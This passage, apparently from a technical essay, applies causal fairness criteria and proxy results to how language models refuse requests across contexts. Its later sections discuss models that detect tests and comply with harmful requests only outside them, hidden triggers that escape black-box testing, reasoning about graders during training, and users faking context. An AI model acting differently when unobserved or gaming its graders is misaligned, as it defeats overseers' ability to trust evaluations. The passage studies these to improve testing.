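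In both situations a further variable Z, such as the tone of the product review or the genre of the film, affects the text but should not affect the prediction. Veitch and colleagues draw each situation as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from every cause to its effect, and divide the text into parts:

- The core, which they write X_Z^⊥, is the part that Z does not affect.
- The surface is the part that Z affects but that has no causal connection to the label.
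- The mixed part has a causal connection to both. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, for example, which more readers then find helpful.

These parts matter because a model is counterfactually invariant exactly when its decision depends only on the core. Nobody has to locate the parts in an actual text.

The label and Z can also be correlated when neither causes the other. One reason is confounding, in which a third factor influences both. If book buyers write more cheerful reviews than clothing buyers and also give more helpful votes, cheerful reviews will get more of those votes even if cheerfulness doesn't make a review more helpful. Another reason is selection, in which the label and Z both affect whether a case enters the dataset. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent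 horror films do, the horror films in the dataset will have better ratings on average, even if the two genres are equally good overall.

Veitch and colleagues call an association *purely spurious* if Y ⊥ X | X_Z^⊥, Z, which means that once the core and Z are known, the rest of the text, including the mixed part, gives no further information about the label.

Their theorem lists what must be true of any counterfactually invariant model:

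| Direction | Source of the association between Y and Z | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label causes the text | Confounding or selection | Separation: f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y |
| The text causes the label | Confounding, no selection | Independence: f(X) ⊥ Z |
| The text causes the label | Selection, no confounding, purely spurious | Separation: f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y |

The proof traces the paths along which the core and Z could carry information about each other. If the label causes the text, the only open path runs through the label. Among cases with the same label, the core is therefore independent of Z. A decision that uses only the core is also independent of Z among those cases, so it satisfies separation.

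If the text and a confounder both affect the label, the core and the confounder are separate causes of the label. They stay unrelated unless cases are selected by label, so without such selection the core is independent of Z. Selecting cases by both label and Z opens a path between the core and Z, and comparing only cases with the same label closes it. But if the mixed part also affected the label, that comparison would open another path through the mixed part, which is why the last row of the table requires a purely spurious association.

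### Penalizing the wrong dependence

Veitch and colleagues tested the theorem by training BERT, an early language model, with a penalty for differences in its predictions across values of Z. One version compared all cases, which pushed the model toward independence. The other compared only cases with the same label, which pushed it toward separation.

In one test, the label was the star rating of a clothing review, so the label caused the text. The researchers attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", and arranged the data so that the suffix helped to predict the rating. Then they swapped the suffixes and counted how many predictions changed. The separation penalty reduced the share that changed to 1.4%, while the best result with the independence penalty was 2.8%. A strong independence penalty also made the model much less accurate. In another test, the model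 predicted whether a product had the tag "clothing", and the researchers swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The independence penalty made these predictions *more* sensitive to the swap.

The running example shows how a penalty can do this. The model with equal error rates in both contexts refuses 39% of questions in the chat and 13.5% in the workspace. To make those refusal rates equal, it can respond less to signs of harm, which discards useful information. It can also detect the workspace and become stricter there, which creates the dependence on context that the penalty was supposed to remove.

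Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, added that calibration is the right criterion when people's inputs affect whether they enter the dataset. For example, a bank may have records only of its own customers, who chose it partly because of their finances and partly because of a protected attribute. They also showed that independence is the right criterion when there is measurement error, such as police bias that affects which crimes are recorded.

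To check the results, they took US census data on income, added a simulated protected attribute and introduced one kind of bias at a time. For each they built a counterfactually invariant model and measured how far it was from satisfying each criterion:

| Bias in the data | Independence gap | Separation gap | Calibration gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement error in the label | 0.0005 | 0.0906 | 0.8158 |
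| Selection by label | 0.1321 | 0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection by input | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, only the gap that theory predicts to be zero is very small. An auditor who checked these models against the wrong criterion would have called all three unfair. With selection by label, the invariant model was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on data without the bias (86.6% against 85.7%).

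### What "harmful" means for a request

To apply the theorem to refusal, someone has to decide what the label Y records.

Suppose a request is harmful if the user intends harm. Intent precedes the prompt and shapes it, so the label causes the text. A context-invariant model must then satisfy separation, but its overall refusal rates may differ between contexts. This remains true if attackers choose their context, for instance by presenting requests as fiction. Intent then causes both the context and the core, and comparing only requests with the same intent still removes the connection between them.

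However, separation follows only if harmful requests have similar cores in both contexts, and this assumption can easily fail. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for malware and 75% of requests for phishing emails in both contexts. If phishing makes up 80% of the harmful requests in the chat and 20% in the workspace, the model refuses 79% of harmful requests in the chat and 91% in the workspace. The model violates separation even though context never changes its decision on any request. Veitch and colleagues name this kind of link between the core and Z as a main limitation of their work, and warn that their penalties then discard more information than necessary. For refusal, comparing error rates within one topic at a time would remove much of the problem.

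Invariance can also reduce accuracy when the association isn't purely spurious. For example, harmful workspace questions might sometimes name a server that the security firm has no permission to test. This clue appears only in the workspace and only in harmful questions, so it belongs to the mixed part. A model that refuses whenever it sees the clue will be more accurate at any base rate, but it isn't counterfactually invariant. Veitch and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to prove that the invariant model is not always the best one.

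Suppose instead that a request is harmful if answering it would substantially help someone do harm, regardless of who asks. A reviewer decides this by reading the prompt, so the text causes the label. The right criterion then depends on how the data arose.

Sometimes the requests are similar and only the labeling differs. A company might have collected most of its chat prompts under a strict labeling policy and most of its workspace prompts under a looser one. The collection date is then a confounder, and an invariant model will refuse equally often in both contexts. Separation would mislead because it would compare the model with labels that are stricter for chat than for the workspace. It would also mislead if reviewers became more lenient when a prompt mentions a security company.

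Test sets are different, because their builders usually choose prompts because they are harmful. Suppose 1,000 plain prompts and 1,000 role-play prompts each include 200 harmful ones, and a model refuses 90% of harmful and 5% of harmless prompts in either form. It refuses 22% of both sets. To focus on role-play attacks, the builder then removes a random 600 of the 800 harmless role-play prompts. The model now refuses 47.5% of the remaining role-play prompts and still 22% of the plain ones. The builder's choice has made independence fail, but separation still holds because the model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts are the same in both forms.

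Other builders select prompts by their text, such as by collecting prompts that got past an earlier model. Whether a prompt got past that model depended on both the request and its context, so plain and role-play prompts in the collection will tend to ask for different things. This is selection by input, and the result of Anthis and Veitch supports asking for calibration here, which means that prompts with the same risk score should be harmful equally often in each context. Live traffic has a similar structure if people choose where to ask partly based on what they want to ask.

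The causal direction reverses again when people write prompts to fit a given label, because the label then causes the text. Veitch and colleagues used data of this kind from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Its annotators received a label such as "contradiction" and then wrote a sentence to fit it. They used words like "not" far more often in contradictions, and a model could exploit that pattern. The separation penalty greatly raised accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation and slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the independence penalty gave no improvement. A safety team that asks contractors for 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts also creates data in which the label causes the text, however it defines harm.

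The choice of penalty already comes up when developers train reward models. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an independence penalty, which groups answers by a feature that should not matter, such as length, and penalizes differences in reward between the groups. People read answers before judging them, so the text causes the label, and this penalty is appropriate if length and ratings are correlated only because of confounding. But some longer answers are better because they contain more, and then the penalty also removes information about quality.

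### When the link between label and context changes

Where the label causes the text, separation also keeps the average loss stable when the link between label and context changes, as the background illustrated with swapped base rates. Makar and D'Amour prove this by sorting cases into four groups, harmful or harmless in one context or the other. A change in the link moves cases between contexts but leaves the total number of harmful and harmless cases the same. Under separation, harmful cases have the same average loss in both contexts, and so do harmless ones, so moving cases between contexts doesn't change the overall average loss.

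They also identified the most accurate model with stable loss, which predicts only from the part of the input through which the label acts. This model satisfies separation, but it violates independence whenever base rates differ and the input carries any information about the label. Its average score in a context combines its averages for harmful and harmless cases, weighted by the base rate, so contexts with a larger share of harmful cases have higher average scores. A developer who requires independence therefore can't use this model.

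Stability also tends to reduce accuracy on the training data. The most accurate model for that data usually violates separation, because it uses the link between label and attribute, which helps only as long as the link holds.

Makar and D'Amour tested these claims on a public collection of chest X-rays. They kept 21,232 studies that showed either definite pneumonia or no abnormality, and used 70% of them for training and validation. They sampled the training data so that 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of the patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of the healthy ones were men. As a result, about 79% of the women and 5% of the men in the training data had pneumonia, so a network could do well just by recognizing sex. Six test sets kept the 30% share but varied the 90% skew, setting it to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95%. At 10%, the link between sex and disease is reversed.

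They compared four networks. One had ordinary training, one had an independence penalty and one had a separation penalty. The last used reweighting, which makes sex and pneumonia appear unrelated by counting some X-rays more than others. With these proportions, each X-ray of a man with pneumonia counts about 6.6 times and each X-ray of a woman with pneumonia about 0.4 times. The method then penalizes any remaining dependence on sex. An appendix by Makar and D'Amour gives the results:

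| Training | Highest minus lowest loss over the six test sets | Separation gap | Independence gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1.21 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Separation penalty | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Independence penalty | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Reweighting with a penalty | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The gaps are differences between women's and men's average predicted probabilities of pneumonia. For separation the comparison is between patients with the same diagnosis.

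The separation penalty did worse than expected from the theory, probably because it had too little data. In every training batch of 64 images, it has to compare women with men among the sick and separately among the healthy, but an average batch contained only two men with pneumonia. Developers would have the same difficulty in any context where harmful requests are rare.

The experiment gives weaker evidence for the conflict between independence and stability. The network with the independence penalty was less stable than the reweighted one, and Makar and D'Amour report a significant t-test, but the difference of 0.04 is about as large as the standard deviations of the two figures (0.029 and 0.045). The way the penalized network equalized its averages is clearer evidence. It learned a dependence on sex in the opposite direction, much as a model might become stricter in the workspace to even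 out its refusals.

Stable loss can also be a sign that a network's predictions vary little between patients. A network that gave every patient the same probability would score zero in all three columns. The reweighted network was not that extreme, but its independence gap of 0.06 is small given that the base rates of women and men differ by 75 points. It implies that the average predicted probabilities for sick and healthy patients differed by only about 0.08.

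A network with such narrow predictions can still rank patients well. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021), by Makar, D'Amour and four other researchers, had shown this with the same X-rays and a similar skew. When sex no longer predicted pneumonia, the network scored a sick patient above a healthy one 75% of the time with reweighting, 71% with the separation penalty, 70% with the independence penalty and 62% with ordinary training. The two simpler penalties were practically equal by this measure, so the choice of criterion mattered less than having enough data to enforce it.

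### Equal rates can hide opposite decisions

The background example of phishing emails and password crackers showed that a model can satisfy separation without being counterfactually invariant. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a simpler example for independence. Let Z and U be the results of two coin tosses, and let the output be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The output is 1 half the time whatever Z is, so it satisfies independence. But changing Z always changes the output. A model would behave like this if it refused one half of all requests in the chat and only the other half in the workspace.

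Fawkes and Evans proved that no set of independence conditions guarantees that the decision stays the same in any minimum share of cases when Z changes. Anthis and Veitch had treated the criteria as equivalent to invariance, but only by assuming that no causal effects happen to cancel out. That assumption is hard to defend for a model trained to have equal rates, because training can equalize the rates by making opposite effects cancel.

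Actual refusal rates limit how many harmful requests could get an answer in at least one context. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in each of two contexts, the 10% it answers may be the same requests in both or entirely different ones, so the total is between 10% and 20%. With ten contexts the range is 10% to 100%, so a model could satisfy separation perfectly and still answer every harmful request in some context. An attacker who can try all ten contexts cares more about this share than about the average across contexts.

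They also show that in almost all models where every variable has a limited set of values, an invariant function must ignore everything that Z affects. If Z affects everything, the only invariant functions are constants. Many fairness researchers believe that race influences nearly every entry in a person's file. If so, a lender's only invariant rules would be to accept everyone or reject everyone.

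A model that responds to meaning could be invariant to the prompt's language without always refusing or never refusing. Translation also changes every word, but it is plausibly one of the exceptions that "almost all" allows, since translators change the words to keep the meaning.

### Testing with rewritten prompts

When a case concerns a person, it is often unclear what the other version of the case would be. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a court rates as high-risk, and ask what it would mean for Bob to be white. Bob might have had white parents, or his parents might have had white parents. The family might have lived in the same majority-Black neighborhood or somewhere else. Each possibility leads to a different file, and no experiment can settle which one is right for the comparison.

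With prompts, a tester can write the second version. Because the tester sets the context, no hidden factor links the context to the request, and the tester doesn't need to know which causal graph is correct. If two models each refuse 90% of harmful requests in both contexts, a paired comparison might show that one never changes its decision while the other changes it on 20% of the requests. Model outputs are often partly random, so the tester should also send each prompt twice, unchanged, to learn how many decisions change by chance.

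Such a test is fair only if the rewriting doesn't change what the user is asking for, which it might. A novelist who asks for a scene in which a burglar opens a safe may need only a convincing scene, while someone who asks how to open that safe needs steps that work. A model that answers the novelist and refuses the other person may be responding to this difference. Tool access raises a similar problem, because a model in a plain chat can only reply with text when told to delete a company's backups, while an AI agent connected to the company's servers could delete them.

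The effect of added context also depends on how harm is defined. Suppose a user adds "I have written permission to test this network". If harm is defined by the answer's effect, the label stays the same, because the answer would be just as useful to a burglar. If harm is defined by the user's intent, the sentence is evidence about the label, though weak evidence because anyone can type it.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) faced the same question in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, for which they built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. With help from experts, they wrote rules for sorting the pairs into three types. A pair is *invariant* if both versions should get the same response, *dependent* if a correct response needs the demographic information, and *agnostic* if either approach is acceptable. A reviewer who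 marks a pair as dependent has to name the specific content that should differ. The same rule would suit refusal, where a reviewer could name what one answer would let an attacker do that the other would not. Demir and colleagues concede that their labels rest on contestable value judgments, and decided to publish the pairs without the scoring rules.

Rewriting can also change things that nobody meant to change. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) warns of this when a language model edits answers to differ in one quality. A program that turns plain requests into role-play will probably also make them longer and more polite. If the model's decisions then change, the length or the politeness could be the cause. A third version that matches the role-play version in length and tone, but has no role-play, would help to separate these explanations.

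Real use is the one context a tester can't create. Every prompt a tester sends is part of a test, and the tester can only remove the signs of it. If a model picks up on a sign that nobody thought to remove, both versions in a pair will look like a test, and the pair will show no difference even if the model behaves differently with real users. Detecting this would require comparing the test results with live traffic, where the only evidence again comes from the statistical criteria.

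## Proofs about proxies: why a hidden context can still affect behavior

A tester who removes the signs of a test from a prompt is trying to hide the context from the model. Fairness researchers examined the same strategy early on, because the obvious way to stop a lender from discriminating by sex is to delete the applicant's sex from the application. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this "fairness through blindness" and explain why it fails.

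### Deleting the attribute

Deleting an entry from a file may not hide it because of redundant encoding, which means that other entries together reveal the deleted one. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a gay man's Facebook profile. Deleting his sex and the sex he is interested in almost surely doesn't hide his orientation, because an informal study had found that the preferences of a man's male friends could predict his own. An older example is redlining, in which a bank refuses or limits loans in certain neighborhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of color. The bank can do this without mentioning race in its rules. Dwork and colleagues add that redundant encodings can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody has noticed them.

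Many weak clues can together reveal an applicant's sex. Suppose that 101 entries in a file each point to the correct sex 60% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. The majority of entries will then be right about 98% of the time. Real entries overlap, so it would take more of them to reach that accuracy, but some are also much stronger clues. Prompts have the same problem. A developer can delete the line that names the security firm, but the prompt will still contain file names, abbreviations and ticket numbers that rarely occur in a public chat.

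Dwork and colleagues proposed starting instead with a measure of how different two people are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability of any decision may then differ between the two people by at most that distance. For refusal, reviewers might place a plain request and its role-play version 0.1 apart, which would allow the chance of refusal to differ by up to ten percentage points. At a distance of zero, the chances must be equal. Dwork and colleagues call choosing the distances one of the most challenging parts of their approach. Reviewers of rewritten prompts face the same difficulty when they have to decide whether a novelist and a burglar are asking for the same thing.

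### Equal outcomes from a blind rule

Blindness causes further problems when a developer also requires equal outcomes. US employment law gives developers a reason to combine the two, since it forbids decisions based explicitly on sex or race and also restricts neutral rules that harm a protected group without justification. Several methods therefore use the protected attribute during training to equalize the rates at which groups receive a favorable decision, then withhold it from the finished model. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) showed that such models reach equal rates by relying on proxies.

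They simulated 2,000 job candidates, about half of them women. Past hiring in the simulation depended only on work experience, and a candidate with about ten years had an even chance of being hired. Men had 11 years on average and women had 5, so men were hired far more often. The data also included hair length, which had not affected hiring. Women's hair was on average more than twice as long as men's. A blind method of the kind described above nearly equalized the hiring rates by favoring long hair. It rejected several women with 12 or more years of experience because their hair was short, and accepted several long-haired men who would not have been hired on experience alone.

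A simplified rule shows why this happens. Hair length in the simulation ran from 0 to 35, with averages of 17.5 for women and 7.8 for men. The rule scores each applicant by adding years of experience to w times hair length. Men average 6 more years of experience and women average 9.7 more units of hair length, so the average scores are equal when w is 6/9.7, or about 0.6. With a cutoff of 16, a woman with 12 years of experience and a hair length of 5 scores 15 and doesn't get the job, while a man with 8 years and a hair length of 15 scores 17 and does.

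The harm depends on how well the other entries reveal the attribute. If they reveal it completely, so that Z = g(X) for some function g, blindness changes nothing, because any rule f(X, Z) can be rewritten as f(X, g(X)), which makes the same decisions without taking the attribute as an input. If they reveal it only in part, the rule favors people who resemble the disadvantaged group, and equally qualified people of the same sex get different decisions.

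Lipton and colleagues also proved that a blind rule is never more accurate than the best rule that uses the attribute openly, if both accept the same share of each group. With those shares fixed, the most accurate rule accepts the people in each group who are most likely to be qualified, which means setting a separate threshold for each group. A blind rule that accepts the same shares either picks the same people or replaces some of them with weaker candidates.

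They found the same pattern in real files from about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's program. Men and women had similar admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by taking a quarter of the women the faculty had judged good enough and relabeling them as rejected. The rest of each file gave only weak clues to gender. Given the files of one woman and one man chosen at random, a model could tell which was which about 59% of the time. Even so, the blind method changed 43 students from admission to rejection, and five of them were women whose files resembled men's. Women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's under an ordinary model and at most 77.6% under the blind method. Separate thresholds raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with less than 1% loss of accuracy.

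*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a rule helps applicants in sub-fields that women have chosen more often, such as human-computer interaction, and hurts applicants in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. A woman who applies to study machine learning is therefore worse off, and the rule may reinforce the imbalance it was meant to correct.

These were examples, and one could suspect the particular training method. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved that the best possible blind rule also relies on proxies. They considered numerical predictions for two groups under independence. The best blind prediction depends on the file only through two numbers, an estimate of the outcome and a quantity Δ proportional to

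P(Z = 1 | X)/q₁ − P(Z = 2 | X)/q₂

where q₁ and q₂ are the groups' shares of the population. Δ is positive if the file makes membership in group 1 more likely than it is for an average person, and negative if it makes membership in group 2 more likely. In other words, it is an estimate of the hidden attribute. They also proved that the best blind rule doesn't in general preserve the ranking of people within a group.

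### A refusal rule with the context hidden

In the running example, suppose a developer deletes every explicit mention of the context and trains the model to refuse equally often in the chat and the workspace. Support ticket numbers appear in 20% of the chat questions and 80% of the workspace questions. They are equally common in harmful and harmless questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the model recognizes harmful questions perfectly.

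| Policy | Refusals in each context | Harmless questions refused | Harmful questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context visible: refuse all harmful questions, and a third of the harmless ones in the workspace | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| Context hidden: refuse all harmful questions, and half of the harmless ones with a ticket number | 460 | 420 | 0 |
| Context hidden: refuse only harmful questions with a ticket number | 80 | 0 | 340 |

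All three policies satisfy independence, but the two with a hidden context make more errors than the one with a visible context. They also treat people in the same context differently. Under the policy with 460 refusals, a chat user with a harmless question has a 50% chance of being refused if they paste in a ticket number and no chance otherwise.

The policy with 80 refusals is worse in practice because it answers 320 of the 400 harmful questions in the chat, and anyone could get an answer by leaving out the ticket number. Training that counts both kinds of error equally would still favor this policy, because it makes the fewest errors of any rule that depends only on harm and ticket numbers.

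This model relies on ticket numbers because it must refuse equally often in both contexts even though their base rates of harmful questions differ. If both contexts received the same questions, or if the developer asked for separation instead, the model could refuse exactly the harmful questions and ignore ticket numbers. Lipton and colleagues also limit their results to rules that equalize outcomes.

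### How large a gap the remaining clues allow

Since some clues to the context will always remain, a developer may want to know how much difference they can make. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derives a ceiling for the case in which the context is either testing or deployment, meaning ordinary use:

gap ≤ B√(2I)

The gap is the difference between the model's average loss in testing and in deployment, and B is the largest possible loss. I is the mutual information between the interaction and the setting, which is how much the interaction reduces uncertainty about the setting, measured here in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If testing and deployment are equally likely, I ranges from 0, when the interaction gives no clues about the setting, to about 0.69, when it reveals the setting completely.

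Let P and Q be the probability distributions of the model's actions in testing and in deployment. The proof, slightly shortened, has four steps.

1. Let TV, the total variation distance, be the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any set of actions. If every action has the same loss in both settings, and that loss lies between 0 and B, the average losses differ by at most B × TV.
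2. Let M be the average of P and Q. It lies halfway between them, at a distance of TV/2 from each. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that the square of such a distance is at most half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Therefore TV²/4 is at most half the divergence of P from M, and at most half the divergence of Q from M.
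3. When the settings are equally likely, the average of those two divergences is exactly the information that the action carries about the setting. Calling this J, we get TV²/4 ≤ J/2, and so TV ≤ √(2J).
4. The model has no access to the setting except through the interaction. Its action therefore can't carry more information about the setting than the interaction does, so J ≤ I. Combining this with the first step gives the bound.

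Suppose a certain phrase occurs in 60% of tests and 40% of real conversations, and nothing else differs. The phrase carries 0.02 nats of information about whether a conversation is a test, so with B = 1 the ceiling on the behavior gap is √0.04 = 0.2. A model could reach this ceiling by complying with a harmful request only when the phrase is missing. It would then comply in 40% of tests and 60% of real conversations, a gap of 0.2.

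Santos-Grueiro warns that even weak clues may allow reliable switching once they add up. If each turn of a conversation adds at most 0.002 nats of information, the gap can be at most about 0.06 after one turn and about 0.63 after 100. An AI agent on a long task can take 250 turns or more, and at that point the limit is at least 1 and no longer rules out any gap.

### Testing the bound

The first step of the proof needs the same loss function in both settings, but Santos-Grueiro lets the loss vary with the setting and writes that the bound doesn't assume equal losses. A counterexample is an agent that deletes a company's backups whenever someone tells it to. The loss is 0 in the test, where the backups are dummy files, and 1 in deployment. If the interaction gives no clue to the setting, the bound is 0, but the gap in loss is still 1. The theorem holds only if the tester scores actions by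 the same rule in both settings, for example by treating the dummy files as real. It then limits how much the model's behavior can differ between settings, but not how much the actual harm can.

The appendix also reaches 2B√(2I), then drops the factor of 2 as a matter of convention. The smaller constant is actually correct because losses here can't be negative. The factor of 2 would be necessary if they could range from −B to B.

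The constant also assumes that testing and deployment are equally likely. Santos-Grueiro notes that other proportions change it but doesn't work out the formula. If p is the probability of testing, M lies closer to the more common setting, at distances of (1 − p)TV from P and p × TV from Q. The same steps then give

gap ≤ B√(I/(2p(1 − p)))

With p = 0.5, this is the original bound. But if only 1% of conversations are tests, 0.02 nats allow a gap of 1, which is the largest possible, so the bound doesn't limit the gap.

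A given clue is no more dangerous when tests are rare, even though the general formula is looser. Rare tests leave little uncertainty about the setting to begin with, so the phrase from the example carries only 0.0008 nats, and the general formula again gives a ceiling of 0.2. The original formula would give 0.04, a fifth of the gap that the phrase makes possible. A developer who estimates I from ordinary logs with few tests in them and then uses the original formula will therefore underestimate the possible gap.

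Even with the right constant, the bound is only a ceiling on the gap in behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined. At each model's best layer, a random test prompt had more than a 70% chance of scoring higher on the probe than a random deployment prompt. Some cutoff on that score would therefore classify at least 61% of a balanced set correctly, so the ceiling for such prompts is at least 0.22. This does not show that any of the models refused less outside tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) stresses that a model may encode the distinction without acting on it. It measures the gap directly by comparing refusals, or another safety measure, on prompts that have the same meaning but differ in how much they look like a test.

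A low ceiling doesn't make a model safe either. Santos-Grueiro's companion paper, *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), describes a similar bound as neither sufficient nor necessary for verifying alignment. A model that helped with every cyberattack in both settings would have a gap of zero, and a model that recognized every test might still refuse to help with cyberattacks in either setting.

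Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, examines how wrong a tester's estimate of a model's failure rate can be. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a trigger is present, and the trigger occurs in one of 10,000 test prompts but in 20% of real ones. A tester who sends 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of never including the trigger. The results then look the same as those of a model that never misbehaves, so the tester has to give both models the same estimate, even though one fails 20% of the time in deployment and the other never does. That estimate will be wrong by at least 10 points on average over the two models, or 9 points after allowing for the 10% chance of hitting the trigger. Srivastava's general formula gives a weaker guarantee, an error of at least 4.5 points. The tester would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger.

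Such a trigger can be unrelated to recognizing tests. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was tested on data with little snow but whose owner lives where it snows all winter.

### Users choose their context

People can't switch their sex or race to get a loan, but chatbot users can change the context with every prompt. This weakens the case for separate thresholds, as the earlier port-scanning question shows. With a missed harm counted as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, refusing in the chat and answering in the workspace had a total loss of 100, compared with 150 for refusing everywhere.

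If k of the 40 chat users with harmful purposes pretend to be in the workspace, each of them gets an answer and adds 4 to the loss, so the total becomes 100 + 4k. Refusing everywhere still has a loss of 150, because it answers no harmful questions and refuses the same harmless users as before. Once 13 of the 40 pretend, the policy that depends on context has the higher loss. A lender who sets thresholds by sex doesn't have this problem, because rejected men can't reapply as women. A context that users can't easily fake, such as a verified company account, is closer to a protected attribute in this respect.

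Training may also give language models reasons to look for signs of testing. A lending model picks up proxies for sex because they helped predict repayment in old records. Reinforcement learning rewards a language model only for answers that satisfy a grader, which can give it an incentive to reason about what the grader checks. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed the model o3 through training that aimed only at capability and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which o3's written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests.

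The increase also depended on incentives. In one scenario, the model's reasoning about evaluation increased during training when the instructions said that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, but not when they said that a score *below* the threshold would. More reasoning of this kind didn't necessarily change what the model did. In a scenario about falsifying a survey, its reasoning about oversight increased, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started.

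If training rewards a model for recognizing how it is being graded, removing one clue may only lead it to rely on others. Santos-Grueiro tried to train models so that a small classifier could no longer easily detect such clues in their last layer, with mixed results. Developers can also reduce I without changing the model, by building tests from real requests and running them with the same tools and instructions as the deployed product. Lenders don't have this option, because a bank can't change men's and women's lives so that their files look alike.

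## Experiments that erase an attribute from a model's representation

A developer who can't remove every clue to the context from a prompt can try to remove information about the context from the model's representation. If a question produced the same internal numbers in the chat and in the workspace, it would get the same answer in both. Fairness researchers have tried this with sex, race and age, and much of their work is about how to tell whether the attribute is gone.

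### Training a model against a probe

The best-known method trains three networks together. An encoder h turns the input X into a representation, a classifier c predicts the label Y from it, and a probe predicts the attribute Z from it. Each training step has four parts:

1. The encoder computes h(X) for a batch of examples.
2. The classifier predicts Y from those numbers, and the probe predicts Z from the same numbers.
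3. The classifier and the probe each adjust their own weights to reduce their own errors.
4. The encoder adjusts its weights to reduce the classifier's errors and *increase* the probe's errors.

The last part relies on gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015 to help models work on data from a new source. A gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly, and training normally moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A gradient-reversal layer sits between the encoder and the probe. It passes the representation to the probe unchanged, but multiplies the gradient that comes back by −λ. The encoder therefore minimizes

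L(c(h(X)), Y) − λ L(probe(h(X)), Z)

where L is the loss and λ sets the strength of the pressure. Suppose that raising one encoder weight would increase the classifier's loss at a rate of 0.2 and the probe's loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the combined rate is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so training raises the weight, which hides the attribute at some cost to the main task. With λ = 0.1, the combined rate is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, and training lowers the weight.

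After fairness researchers had adopted the method for protected attributes, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Representation via Representations*, brought a fairness version back to the problem of new data sources. They treated the source of each example, such as a hospital, as the sensitive attribute. Their analysis also shows that, with two sources, the best possible probe's success rates on the two add up to 1 plus the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. If a probe is right 60% of the time in both the chat and the workspace, that means the distance is at least 0.2. If a probe does no better than chance, the distance is zero only if no other probe could do better, and a developer rarely knows whether that is true.

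### Race, gender and age in tweets

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether a different probe could do better. They trained small text classifiers on two harmless tasks, predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative and predicting whether it mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the tweet author's race, gender and age. Each dataset had about 160,000 training tweets, split equally among the categories, so a random guess would be right half the time.

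During training with gradient reversal, the probe's accuracy fell to within four points of 50%, which looked like success. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same design on its output. The new probe did better in every case:

| Task | Attribute | New probe, no erasure | New probe, after erasure | Task accuracy before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
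| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The training probe's score was misleading because it measured one probe against an encoder that changed at every step, while the new probe had a fixed target. Part of the leak seems to have come from rare words. Tweets whose race label the new probes consistently got right contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes did no better than chance, perhaps because those words appeared too seldom in training to be neutralized. Ticket numbers and internal abbreviations in a prompt are similarly rare.

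Strengthening the erasure method helped only somewhat. Using five training probes at once cut the recovery of race from the sentiment classifier to 54.8%, but with ten the classifier couldn't learn its task. Elazar and Goldberg also built a dataset in which race and sentiment were correlated. On this dataset, a new probe recovered race 73.5% of the time without erasure and 60.6% with erasure. Five training probes reduced this to 58.6%, but every other stronger version of the method that left the classifier working made race easier to recover, in one case 70.8% of the time. The correlated dataset is the closer match for refusal, since harmful requests are more common in some contexts than in others.

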